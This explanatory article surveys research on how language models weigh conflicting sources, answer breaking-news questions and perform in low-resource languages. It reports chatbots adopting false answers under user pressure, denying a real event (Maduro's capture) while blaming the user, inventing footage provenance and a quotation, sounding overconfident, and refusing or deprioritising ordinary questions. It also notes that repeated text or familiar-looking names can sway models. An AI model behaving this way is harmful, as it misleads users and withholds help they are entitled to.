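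When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD gave them about the same weight whether or not the model could answer correctly from memory. The weight averaged 0.375 on questions that the small model Llama 3.1 8B could answer this way, and 0.367 on the rest. Pham and Tran then looked at 267 questions that the model could answer alone but for which it received wrong facts. It answered 20% of them wrong with an ordinary prompt and 70% wrong with AdaCAD. When the facts were correct, however, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

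Pham and Tran's alternative keeps the two sources separate. The model states what it knows about the supplied facts several times, and statements it repeats consistently count for more. A small program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts it for r, the share of contexts that are right. For example, an answer from the context might have a 50% chance of being right in the setting where the program learned, where 25% of contexts were right. In a setting where 75% are right, the answer's odds are nine times higher, which raises its probability to 90%. The system answers only if the best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right.

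When Pham and Tran supplied the true share of correct contexts, their system beat the best competing method on GRACE by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse. But they had developed it on GRACE, and it did less well elsewhere. On a test where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the version based on Llama scored −29.1 and a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5; always abstaining would have beaten both. On questions about housing law, which the model often got wrong from memory, reading the supplied text worked better than the system.

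The larger obstacle for unsettled questions is that nobody knows r. A developer could estimate it for each kind of question by checking old pages against facts that have since been established. It would probably be much lower for reports from the first hour after a disaster than for tables of melting points. Even a good estimate only describes an average page, so a model that finds two conflicting pages still has to choose between them.

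### What makes a model believe a page?

In an early study, relevance to the question had the strongest influence on which source models followed. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested models of the time on pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They removed the web addresses and recorded which passage each model's answer matched. Models' answers matched a passage considerably more often when it included an added sentence saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made answers match the passage less often. A page written to match a common search could therefore influence a model's answer more than a better page that addressed the question less directly.

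Models' answers also depend on the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and were attributed to invented sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but academic titles made little difference.

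This ranking is a reasonable default, but it ignores a source's record and interests. It would have placed the Bolivian defence ministry, which claimed that nobody was injured, above a witness who had seen the casualties.

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn the ranking. All 13 models favoured a social media user's table over a government table when they saw the user's table twice and the government's once. It made little difference whether the two copies came from the same user or different users. But when the user table appeared only once, with two users named as its sources, the models generally favoured the government table. They were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources, although a second copy can add evidence only if it comes from a separate source.

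Explicitly telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by almost 80%. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current chatbot might resist repetition better. In a separate test, they offered the option "Can't be answered". Even when neither table named a source and nothing in them could settle the question, only one of the 13 models gave this option more than half of the probability on average.

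Models also respond to the names of particular publications. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose among three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping only the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist names, and telling them not to be biased had little effect.

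A model's preference for a named source can reflect real knowledge of that source's competence. When comparing research papers, models chose the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the service's handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this reliance on familiar-looking names.

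More recent models behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the model chose only one. In the median case, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference. The experiment shows that a site's name can outweigh a relevant difference in content, though choosing a hotel is different from judging a disputed fact.

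Models can also favor a passage because its date is recent. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. Passages with newer dates rose, in one case by 95 places, and the average date of the top ten moved forward by up to 4.78 years. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, however, removing every date did not significantly change how well models recognized the type of conflict. The models seemed to identify old pages from phrases such as "as of" or "former". An old story with a new date, like the report of United Airlines' bankruptcy, could mislead a model that responds to the printed date.

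The evidence on confident language and claimed authority comes mainly from conversations. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested small open models on questions they had already answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user contradicted the right answer, confidently asserted a false one, repeated it and finally appealed to an authority. The models adopted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Because the pressure built up over several turns, we can't tell from these figures how much the appeal to authority contributed, and a web page may have less influence than a persistent user.

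A model that gives in may still be able to produce the right answer. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had given in, it answered correctly 16 times when asked again with the whole conversation included, and 42 times with only the original question and a neutral reply included. Other models showed a smaller difference or none. If someone disputes a chatbot's answer without offering new evidence, asking the question again in a new conversation is therefore an easy check.

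A model can't check for copied passages without information about where the text came from, but labelling each passage with its source may not help much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) cites a test in which keeping the labels raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points overall and lowered it on one set of questions. A model also needs information linking a source's name to its reliability on the question at hand.

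### What a good source adds

Models do much better when someone has already found and assessed the evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They were scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, which ranges from 0 to 1.

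According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's struggled to find useful pages. When the researchers gave the models the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact article summaries, scores more than tripled on average, and the best setup rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

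The comparison exaggerates how much curated evidence helps in general, because the summaries came from PolitiFact, whose ratings the models had to predict. The summaries therefore came close to containing the answers. A low score without them also doesn't always mean that a model had the facts wrong, since it might reasonably rate a claim "Half True" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly True". But the experiment shows that the models could use a reliable assessment when they had one, and that more reasoning was a poor substitute.

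Nearly 99% of the sources that models found for themselves and cited in the PolitiFact test were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, although they leaned to the political left. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) similarly reports that left-leaning and centrist outlets received more than 98% of the news citations in AI search services. It is unclear how much of this pattern comes from the models, the search engines or the supply of articles online. Readers who distrust those outlets may find even correct answers unconvincing.

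A database of fact-checks is most useful for claims that are often repeated. When a politician repeats a debunked statistic, the model can retrieve the earlier fact-check and see whether anything has changed since. A new claim has no earlier fact-check, so the model has to judge the conflicting sources itself.

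## How accurate are models on breaking news?

Leading chatbots now answer most questions about the day's news correctly, as long as someone has published the answer and the question contains no mistake. In a large test in February 2026, the best four chose the correct answer from five options more than 90% of the time. Chatbots do much worse when a question contains a false assumption, when they have to judge a fake picture, or when the software around the model doesn't run a web search.

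### Why early reports go wrong

The first people to speak about an event have usually seen only part of it. A hospital can count the injured who arrive, but not those still under the rubble, and a minister in the capital depends on reports from whoever has managed to phone. Counts of confirmed deaths therefore tend to rise. An early count can also be too high, for example if two hospitals both count a patient who moved between them.

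Repetition can make a rumour look like a confirmed fact. If a radio station reports that a witness heard of ten deaths and a website repeats the number, a newspaper may then write that "multiple reports" put the toll at ten. The newspaper's version sounds the most certain, although it is the furthest from the witness.

Pictures mislead in a different way, because people pass off old footage as new or generate fake images. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia presented as footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. When US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the US government confirmed the capture but at first released no pictures of him in custody, according to the European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*.

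Fake images spread after Nicolás Maduro's capture. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one X user said he had used AI to make an image of soldiers in combat fatigues escorting Maduro. In authentic images, his escorts were not in fatigues. Because the capture was real, a model that treated it and the fake image as a single claim would have been wrong about one of them.

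### How an answer should change

An answer about a developing event should include the time its information was current and separate what officials have confirmed from what others have reported and what is still unknown. The table shows answers of this kind to the question of how many people died in the explosion at the barracks in Viacha, based on what was public at each point.

| Time of the question | Sample answer |
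|---|---|
| About an hour after the blast | "I found no confirmed death toll. The defence minister has just reported at least 58 people injured and mentioned preliminary reports of deaths, but he has not confirmed any. The ministry's earlier statement that nobody was hurt was wrong." |
| Late on 4 September | "As of late this evening, the defence minister has confirmed two deaths. At least seven people are missing, so the toll may rise." |
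| Early on 5 September | "The latest confirmed toll I found is two, from late last night. The base commander has since named 14 people whom rescuers have not located, but he stressed that this is not a list of the dead." |
| 7 September | "Officials have confirmed seven deaths as of today. Others are still missing, so the final toll is unknown." |
| After 29 September | "Fifteen people died. Prosecutors returned the remains of the last six victims to their families on 29 September, after genetic tests." |

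The model can correct the ministry's first claim within an hour, but it has to treat the death toll as provisional until the genetic tests are complete. The confirmed count becomes more useful over the first week, though it still leaves out anyone officials have not found or identified.

A date alone is sometimes too imprecise. Three days after the blast, the reported toll rose from seven to nine in about nine hours, so an answer from that morning could have been out of date by the evening. If someone asks again later in the same conversation, the model should run a new search instead of repeating its earlier answer.

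### A test on the day's news

In early 2024, chatbots could hardly handle current news. The Reuters Institute's *'I'm unable to'* describes a test in ten countries in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the top five headlines on particular news sites. ChatGPT returned no news more than half of the time, and Bard returned none 95% of the time. Only 8% to 10% of the requests to ChatGPT produced a current top story.

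Two years later, chatbots were far better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six of them from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC News services (US and Canada, French-speaking Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles, for a total of 2,100.

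Each question was in the article's language and asked for a specific detail, such as the city that hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Each question had one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. All six chatbots answered the same questions at the same time, with web search on.

| Chatbot | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
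| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions. But Grok 4, from a different company, did almost as well, so that advantage can't explain the high scores in general.

Every chatbot scored higher on multiple-choice questions. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked a new set of questions both with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70% and 71% without them, depending on which of three language models marked the answers. Without options, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the least (11 percentage points) and GPT-4o mini's fell the most (22). People who ask about the news don't normally supply five possible answers, so the scores without options are a better guide to ordinary use.

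Chatbots answered 89% to 97% of the US and Canadian questions correctly with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Even without search, they beat the 20% expected from random guessing, partly because many articles reported new developments in stories that the models already had some information about. Grok 4 gained the most from search, which cut its errors from 12.2 to 0.8 per 25 questions.

### Most errors begin with the search

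Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Retrieval problems therefore accounted for 71.5% of the errors. The chatbot found the right page but misread it in only 3.3% of cases. Retrieval was clearly the main problem, although the exact shares are uncertain because all three models agreed on the cause only 54.5% of the time.

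Retrieval also helps explain why every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, but they often relied on English pages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure was 7% in the BBC Hindi article and 10% to 12% in English maritime reports. The chatbots found and gave the English figure. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions, so asking a second one would often not have exposed the mistake.

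The language of the sources explains only part of the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more stories on local news, transport and education, topics on which chatbots were less accurate in every language. Suzgun and colleagues also ran all the tests from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages, so someone searching from India might get better results.

The Hindi example also shows a limit of the study. Suzgun and colleagues treated the BBC's figure as correct, but the English reports covered a different group or period, and 10% to 12% may be a reasonable answer to a more general question. In another case, the BBC rounded the length of the India-Bangladesh border to 2,500 miles, and a chatbot that chose the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles) got no credit. Some of the recorded errors were therefore disagreements between sources, and a good answer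 would have mentioned both figures.

More importantly, every question in the main test had an answer in a BBC article. The study therefore measures how well chatbots find a published fact, not how well they respond when nobody has established one. In Viacha, the equivalent question would have been how many injured people the minister had reported, not how many people had died. None of the five options was "not yet known", so a chatbot could not get credit in the main test for recognizing that a fact had not been established.

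The BBC is also easier to find than most outlets, although it tries to restrict AI companies' use of its articles. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but was still right 90.4% of the time, so most of the answers must have been available elsewhere. A fact that only one small local paper has reported would be harder to find.

### Questions that contain a mistake

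People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in some of the questions. For example, a BBC article had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. Chatbots could choose 53%, one of four other percentages, or "Insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice.

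Another altered question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, although the article described the nine people who died. Each of the five answer choices added up to nine people, so a chatbot could have caught the mistake without searching.

Four chatbots each answered 100 altered questions and scored between 19% and 70%. They had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days.

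| Chatbot | Right answers | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at detecting false premises, but Grok 4 answered more questions correctly. Detecting a false premise and choosing the right option are separate steps. A chatbot may choose "insufficient information" because it found no figure from the Heritage Foundation, without detecting that the question named the wrong organization. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's lead to its search, which often led it to the right answer even when it missed the false premise. In its reasoning, Claude often identified the false premise but then chose a wrong option.

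In a conversation, noticing the mistake may matter more than the final choice. A chatbot that replied, "The figure is 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform" would have told the user everything they needed, but would have lost the point in this test if it then chose 53%. However, Suzgun and colleagues gave models credit for noticing the mistake while reasoning, and users may not read that reasoning. GPT-5 did badly by both measures, accepting the false premise 64% of the time and scoring 19% accuracy, close to the 17% expected from guessing.

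These questions were deliberately misleading and all in English, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. Newer versions have since replaced these chatbots and may handle such questions better.

### Answers that sound too certain

Public broadcasters found many more problems than the high multiple-choice scores would suggest. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the EBU, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact, added opinions of its own, and gave enough context.

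The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini did worst, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The rates for the other three chatbots ranged from 30% to 37%. The chatbots had improved in the BBC's own evaluations, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later.

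Questions about changing events were among the hardest. For the death toll of the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, 47% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The journalists asked about Myanmar about two months after the earthquake, when most of the early confusion had passed. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that chatbots often combine articles from different dates. A chatbot that did this with Viacha might report 58 injured and nine dead as if both figures were from the same time.

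Copilot made a similar mistake about a much simpler fact. When asked who the pope was, it named Francis, then added that he had died on 21 April 2025. It had found the news of his death but didn't use it to correct its answer.

The EBU's report discusses overconfidence. The chatbots it tested declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. NewsGuard's audits recorded a similar decline in refusals. Most of the questions had answers, so the low refusal rate does not by itself show overconfidence. The journalists' comments are more informative. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had tried to fill a gap with explanation instead of simply saying "we don't know". The Georgian broadcaster GPB wrote that chatbots imitate "journalistic authority – without journalistic rigor", through a confident tone and the structure of a polished article.

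A confident chatbot can also reject a true premise. When Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Training chatbots to challenge false premises could make this mistake more common, so developers should test them on surprising true claims as well as false ones.

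The EBU study did not compare the chatbots' stated confidence with their accuracy, so its evidence on overconfidence is mainly journalists' impressions and examples. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. That is a reason to look at their examples, many of which are easy to check, rather than rely only on the overall percentage.

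### The capture of Maduro

On the morning of Maduro's capture, shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, Wired asked four chatbots the same question about it, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Wired used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that the capture had happened, and ChatGPT blamed the user's supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and social media misinformation.

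The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. The capture had happened only hours earlier, so no model could have learned about it in training, and the two that answered correctly must have used newer information. This supports the Tow Center's view that ChatGPT failed because it did not search. This comparison is also fairer than the Tow Center's, because all four services were asked the question at about the same time.

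A couple of hours later, ChatGPT did not repeat the denial to Marcus. He suspected that OpenAI's staff had fixed that answer by hand. ChatGPT may just as well have run a search only the second time, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system failed because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted fewer resources to it, CJR reported. If the system flagged the question because it sounded implausible, it should have checked more carefully instead, since what a model learned in training is least useful for judging surprising claims about current events.

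Wired asked one question on one morning, so its test can't show how often chatbots deny real events. But such a denial does more harm than an outdated answer, because someone who has read an accurate report is told that it was misinformation and may then distrust the outlet that published it.

### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact came closer to testing how chatbots behave without an authoritative source. From February 2026, its staff asked three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 about claims it was investigating, just before it published its findings and again afterwards. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It listed 33 from before publication and six from after.

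Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted as real a fake picture of the Ryanair plane window through which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. Chatbots also mistook real footage for fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Making chatbots more suspicious of pictures would therefore not solve the problem.

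Some wrong answers included convincing details. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT replied that the video matched footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv. It gave the street, the date, and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. These details were false, though such details normally suggest that someone has traced a video to its origin.

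After Full Fact published its checks, the chatbots corrected many of their mistakes, often citing the checks. All three that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed their answers. Of the six errors they made after the checks, five were earlier mistakes they had not corrected. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which withdrew a quotation it had invented from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied that he was the mayor.

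These corrections show that a published fact-check can make a chatbot more accurate, but the chatbot may have repeated Full Fact's conclusion without getting better at examining evidence. If so, it would need another published fact-check to identify the next fake picture.

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces rather than their consumer products, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI added that Full Fact had given the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the pictures. The chatbots may not have been able to open the links, but in that case they should have said they couldn't see the pictures. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when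 Gemini could have found Full Fact's published checks by searching, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before then.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to notice that a policy had changed. A model therefore needs to check the date of its information even when a subject isn't in the headlines.

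### Why the figures differ

The studies asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | Details from that day's BBC articles | Choosing a wrong option | 4% to 31% of answers, depending on the chatbot |
| Suzgun and colleagues, no options | The same kind of details | Not matching the article | 29% to 30% on average |
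| EBU | News questions from the public | A significant problem of any kind | 45% of answers (20% for accuracy alone) |
| Full Fact | Claims it was about to check | A major error | 39 errors, with no published total of answers |

The 95% accuracy reported by Suzgun and colleagues can't be compared directly with the EBU's 45% failure rate, because many answers in the EBU study failed for their sources or missing context, which Suzgun and colleagues did not score. On accuracy alone, the EBU's error rate was 20%, lower than the 29% to 30% that Suzgun and colleagues measured without answer options. The older chatbots in the EBU study were not necessarily more accurate, though, because the EBU included easy questions such as where Elon Musk is from.

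The EBU's instructions may also have added to the sourcing problems. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which people don't usually make when they ask for news. This request could lead the chatbot to cite an unsuitable page or credit the broadcaster with something it had not reported.

Full Fact's total can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many answers were right. Its staff also chose claims that were misleading enough to need a fact-check, so its questions were harder than a typical person's. NPR also chose misleading claims for its test of foreign propaganda, and the chatbots mostly debunked them. But those claims had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so reliable sources had had time to respond to many of them. NPR reported that the chatbots did better than search engines and the AI summaries above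 search results, so results for one kind of AI product may not apply to another.

None of these tests measures how often a chatbot recognizes that a fact is still unknown. Full Fact's questions came before its own checks, but careful investigation could already have answered most of them. So a chatbot could score well on every test in the table and still invent a death toll in the first hour after an explosion.

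### Warnings and searches

Search engines faced this problem before chatbots did. During a fast-changing event, interest in a topic can "travel faster than the facts", according to Google's *Helping you evaluate information online*. In 2021, Google introduced a notice that begins, "It looks like these results are changing quickly." The notice appears when Google's systems detect a fast-moving topic that a range of sources has not yet covered, and it advises people to check back later.

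Google's breaking-news notice seems to be rare. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches three times, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The notice appeared for two searches in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. The researchers took their search terms from social media posts and ran them on fixed dates, so few would have concerned an event unfolding at the time. The low counts therefore don't show that Google usually misses breaking news.

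A different notice, which warned that results might be unreliable, stopped appearing around August 2024, but Robertson and colleagues found that the quality of the results had hardly changed. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't mean that the results are reliable.

Besides advising people to come back later, a chatbot can compare the dates of the pages it finds and treat a topic as unsettled if the pages are all only a few hours old, if the newer ones give different figures, or if they all rely on one official. It can then give the latest confirmed figure with its time and name the event that would settle the question, such as the end of a rescue operation.

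A chatbot should always search before it denies that a recent event happened. An unnecessary search takes a few seconds and costs some money, but a false denial can convince someone that a real event was a hoax. If the chatbot can't search, it should give the date when its training ended and explain that the event may have happened since.

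## What happens when little has been published?

The facts about a major explosion usually come out within days or weeks. For many smaller places, less widely written languages and rare subjects, the facts may never appear online, or may appear where a model won't find them. A model can lack the answer for three different reasons:

- The model learned little about the subject, although the information is online. For example, Nigeria publishes its fertility rate, but a model may not remember it. A good search can fix this.
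- The web holds little on the subject. A search then returns whatever someone happens to have published, which may be poor or false.
- People nearby know the answer, but nobody has put it online. A nurse knows when her clinic opens, and the only remedy is to ask her or someone who has been there.

### What models know about Nigeria

A model may answer a question in Yoruba incorrectly because it lacks the fact or because it handles the language poorly. To separate these causes, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics. It asked each question in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria, and about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The correct answers came from each country's official statistics.

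In English, the models averaged about 50% on the British and American figures but only 20% on the Nigerian ones. When the researchers asked about Nigeria in Yoruba, the average fell to 11%. The table shows how five of the models did on the Nigerian questions.

| Model | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
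| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Missing knowledge was therefore a bigger problem than language, especially for the strongest models. Letting the models reply in English to questions in Yoruba raised their average score by only 1.9 points. But the models answered more of the same questions correctly when asked in English, so they may have known some of the facts and misunderstood the Yoruba questions. Afolabi and colleagues go too far when they infer that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact.

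The Nigerian test is narrow, since 81 of its 100 answers came from a single survey report. But Claude Opus 5 showed the same weakness in a larger English test covering all 54 African countries. It scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the statistics scores are low because the figures are published in PDF tables, while models learn mostly from ordinary prose. If so, a search tool that can read those tables would help more than further training.

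The models had to reply with only an answer, and a refusal counted as wrong, so these scores don't show how readily they would have admitted ignorance. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), an exploratory test of a small, older model, Llama 3 8B, found frequent refusals. Only 11.4% of the model's responses offered a fact, and refusals were especially common for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Pacific islands. The audit didn't check whether the facts were right. Declining may have been the best this model could do from memory, but people in those regions got less help from it.

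Rich, English-speaking countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census data, local news and Reddit discussions. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. Gao and colleagues note that search engines often index county newsletters and municipal reports poorly, so a model can search and still miss the best source.

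Even where local news is online, chatbots may use less of it than search engines do. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with three search engines on 1,901 events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in their own language, 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned were domestic. The share for language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. These figures don't measure errors. A foreign newspaper can be accurate about a local event, though it is less likely to have had a reporter there.

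### Health questions in Hausa

The choice of model can matter more than the language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matching questions in English and Hausa about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease. In one, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment. Stopping then is dangerous because the standard course lasts six months and ending it early encourages drug resistance.

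Two fluent Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, on a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model from Google's Gemini family scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the markers judged none of its answers harmful.

The markers initially rated 38% of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, compared with 5% in English. They disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harm, and the Hausa figure fell to 25% once they settled those cases. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. The study used only 12 questions and one leading model, but the gap between that model and the small ones is too large to dismiss. It matters in practice because people with unreliable internet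 access may have only a small model to consult.

*AfrIFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking on health and culture in African languages, shows a similar pattern. Most models scored lower in Wolof, Twi and Yoruba, but GPT-5.2 scored much higher than the rest. Giving models the relevant evidence did not consistently help, so a successful search may not be enough for weaker models.

Much of the evidence on South Asian languages concerns refusals of harmful requests rather than factual questions. Oladimeji and colleagues cite IndicSafe, a test of models in 12 of these languages. The models' responses to the same request agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. When Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on factual questions about the day's news, the chatbots did worst in Hindi, largely because they relied on English pages.

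### Confidence outside English

Measurements suggest that when a model knows less about a place, it often doesn't become less confident to match, though it would be more useful if it did. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports results for several open models on a multiple-choice exam in many languages. In languages with plenty of digital text, Qwen 2.5 answered 54.9% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.17. In languages with little digital text, its accuracy fell to 35.1% and its calibration error rose to 0.27. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.60.

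Further training can add to the problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that teaching models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages that the training did not include, without making them more accurate. A developer who checks a model's confidence only in English could miss this. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), an earlier study partly corrected poor calibration outside English by adjusting confidence scores with examples from several languages.

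Models also give confident wrong answers in widely used languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, 11% of its answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin.

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models claimed to support languages whose text they could not reliably identify, so asking a model whether it can handle a language is not a reliable check. Models also invent more in small European languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026) compared English, German, Danish and Icelandic in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* and found the most unsupported statements in Icelandic. The smallest of their five models, Qwen3-0.6B, made at least one unsupported statement in up to 60% of its answers, while larger models generally did better.

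### When sources in two languages disagree

Someone who asks about a small place may get a local page and an English page that contradict each other. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this kind of conflict by inserting two contradictory sentences about invented facts, each in a different language, into real news articles. For instance, an English article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of a band called Cinderfax, while a Chinese one might name John Ashwren. They asked 12 models who the singer was.

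To measure the effect of language, they repeated each test with the languages of the two articles swapped. If a model answered "Ashwren" when that name was in the Chinese article and "Delcroft" after the swap, it had followed the Chinese text both times. The tests used Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish, and the collections of articles ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 words.

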